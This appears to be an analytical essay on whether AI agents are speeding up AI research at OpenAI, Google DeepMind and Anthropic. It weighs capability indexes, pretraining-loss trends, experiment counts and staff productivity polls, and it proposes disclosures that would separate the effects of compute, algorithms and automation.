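### Steadier trends at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's own capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's industry index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. TechRadar cautions that the two indexes combine different benchmarks, so the 17% difference may mean very little.

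Even an exact figure wouldn't be enough to separate the effect of more training compute from that of better algorithms. If OpenAI's index has the same scale as Epoch AI's, where a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, then a gain of 16.4 points corresponds to a 12-fold increase in effective compute. OpenAI could achieve that with five times the training compute and algorithms 2.5 times as efficient, or with three times the compute and algorithms four times as efficient.

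OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of agent inference a day by October, yet the company's index had risen only slightly faster than the industry's. This counts somewhat against the view that agents have doubled the pace at Anthropic, though agents may help Anthropic more, or their help may take longer to affect OpenAI's scores. But the contrast between the two companies gives some support to nostalgebraist's view, since OpenAI had already gotten its speed-up from reasoning models.

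Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress hadn't sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

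In late November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. This could be true even if the pace of progress held steady, because a company needs more research effort each year to keep the same pace when ideas get harder to find, and agents may have supplied that effort. Given the lag of six or seven months behind Gemini 4, much of the help agents gave Google in autumn 2026 would also appear only in 2027 models.

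### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The sevenfold speed-up comes from a different measure, pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this loss for the company's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures it on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of the training data.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability *p* to each token before seeing it, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*. GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 means it typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40%. A 2026 model with a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%, was the first to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

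*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Such a change is larger than steady growth in compute would predict. A typical scaling law has the form

loss = *E* + *kC*^(−*a*),

where *C* is effective compute, *k* and *a* are constants, and *E* is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text. Suppose the floor is 0.5, the loss is 0.9, and ten times the effective compute removes 30% of the gap between them. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss to 0.78, and the second only to about 0.70. With steady growth in effective compute, the loss should fall more slowly each year.

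Effective compute can grow through chips or algorithms, and a given increase has the same effect on the loss either way. In the example, the company could reach 0.78 with ten times as much physical compute, algorithms ten times as efficient, or twice the compute and algorithms five times as efficient. Relying only on more compute would make the final run ten times as expensive, while relying only on better algorithms would leave its price unchanged but might have required years of experiments.

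OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only "in a smaller part" to automation. It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, gives a plausible account of how that could happen. In this account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips grew. Once it fixed the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of research at once and then use the spare chips for several larger runs. Most of the credit would go to chips and human research from 2024 and 2025, and very little to agents' inference. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that any alternative must improve on.

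The slow start also makes the ratio look more dramatic. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at the first line's rate. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer and the figures don't correct for that, each token would have been harder to predict, which could have hidden some progress. Ord worries that the shape of the graph may be a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test data are limited.

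Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can raise a model's capability without lowering its loss, so a flat loss doesn't mean that the models stopped improving. Kaplan (2026) described this problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to OpenAI that also published Anthropic's own loss curve. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, gives some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models.

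| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scores 15.5 points more than GPT-4o with the same loss, about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would add on Epoch AI's scale. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points less. The loss record therefore leaves out most of what OpenAI achieved in 2024 and 2025. It may show a return to pretraining more than a faster pace overall, which would fit the modest rise in OpenAI's capability index.

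Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, many of them much less. At the $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation used earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million. The public estimate for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, was 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger final training runs therefore probably explain little of the improvement in the 2026 models, though the largest models may be exceptions.

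### More code and more experiments

Companies can measure research activity more easily than progress. Salvaggio notes that by May 2026, Claude was writing 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. But this share could rise to 99% without producing a better training method if the extra code were for internal tools or unsuccessful experiments.

OpenAI tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that the rise coincided with greater use of Codex and more available compute. If chips and experiments per researcher both double, agents may have done a lot of useful work or may only have kept the new chips in use.

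Extra experiments also tend to be less valuable. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because an idea took a day or two to implement. Researchers presumably skipped the ones they thought least promising. If the second-best experiment yields half as much information as the best, the third-best a third as much, and so on, running 40 experiments instead of 10 yields only 46% more information but quadruples the chip bill.

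Researchers' estimates of their own productivity have a similar problem. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice the average they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very loose evidence.

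Still, a 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubled pace for the company. If labour accounts for about a third of research input, as in the earlier estimate based on salaries, 12 times the labour raises research effort by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. The other two thirds of the input, mostly compute, would limit the gain.

Naam sees a growing gap between how agents perform on benchmarks and in real work. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success in real use grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizon had predicted. A company's benchmark scores can therefore start rising faster before its research speeds up.

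### Disclosures that would separate the causes

Cunningham and colleagues list three unknowns that AI companies could feasibly clarify publicly: how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide R&D spending among inputs, and how much of their technical progress comes from AI.

Knowing how the spending is split would help because two companies can each increase their R&D compute spending from $10 billion one year to $30 billion the next while making very different changes within that total.

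| Use of R&D compute | First year, both | Second year, company A | Second year, company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' inference | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $9 billion |
| Experiments | $7.5 billion | $22.5 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Final training runs | $2 billion | $6 billion | $4.5 billion |

If both companies' models began to improve twice as fast, agents would be a good explanation at company B, where spending on agents rose 18-fold while other spending slightly more than doubled. At company A, all three kinds of spending tripled, so the spending split gives no reason to single out agents. Better agents might still have done more with each dollar there, so outsiders would also need to know which advances came from AI.

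A company could measure its algorithmic progress by training a model once a year with its latest methods, using 10²⁴ FLOP each time, and publishing the loss on the same held-out text. Because the compute is fixed, more chips couldn't improve the result. At the same prices as before, the run would cost only about $1.6 million. A second run at 10²⁵ FLOP, for $16 million, would help detect methods that work better at larger scale. Neither run would measure progress in reinforcement learning, which would need its own fixed-budget test.

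Companies can also compare base models if they share a test. Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's held-out code and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokens, so the losses are directly comparable. Outsiders would also need to know the training compute to learn what each company spent to reach its loss.

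Anthropic already has much of this information, since it gave METR data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute and agents' inference. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep particular techniques secret, but a weaker one to withhold a three-way split of spending, which would show rivals where the money went but not what the researchers found. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish indicators of self-improvement.
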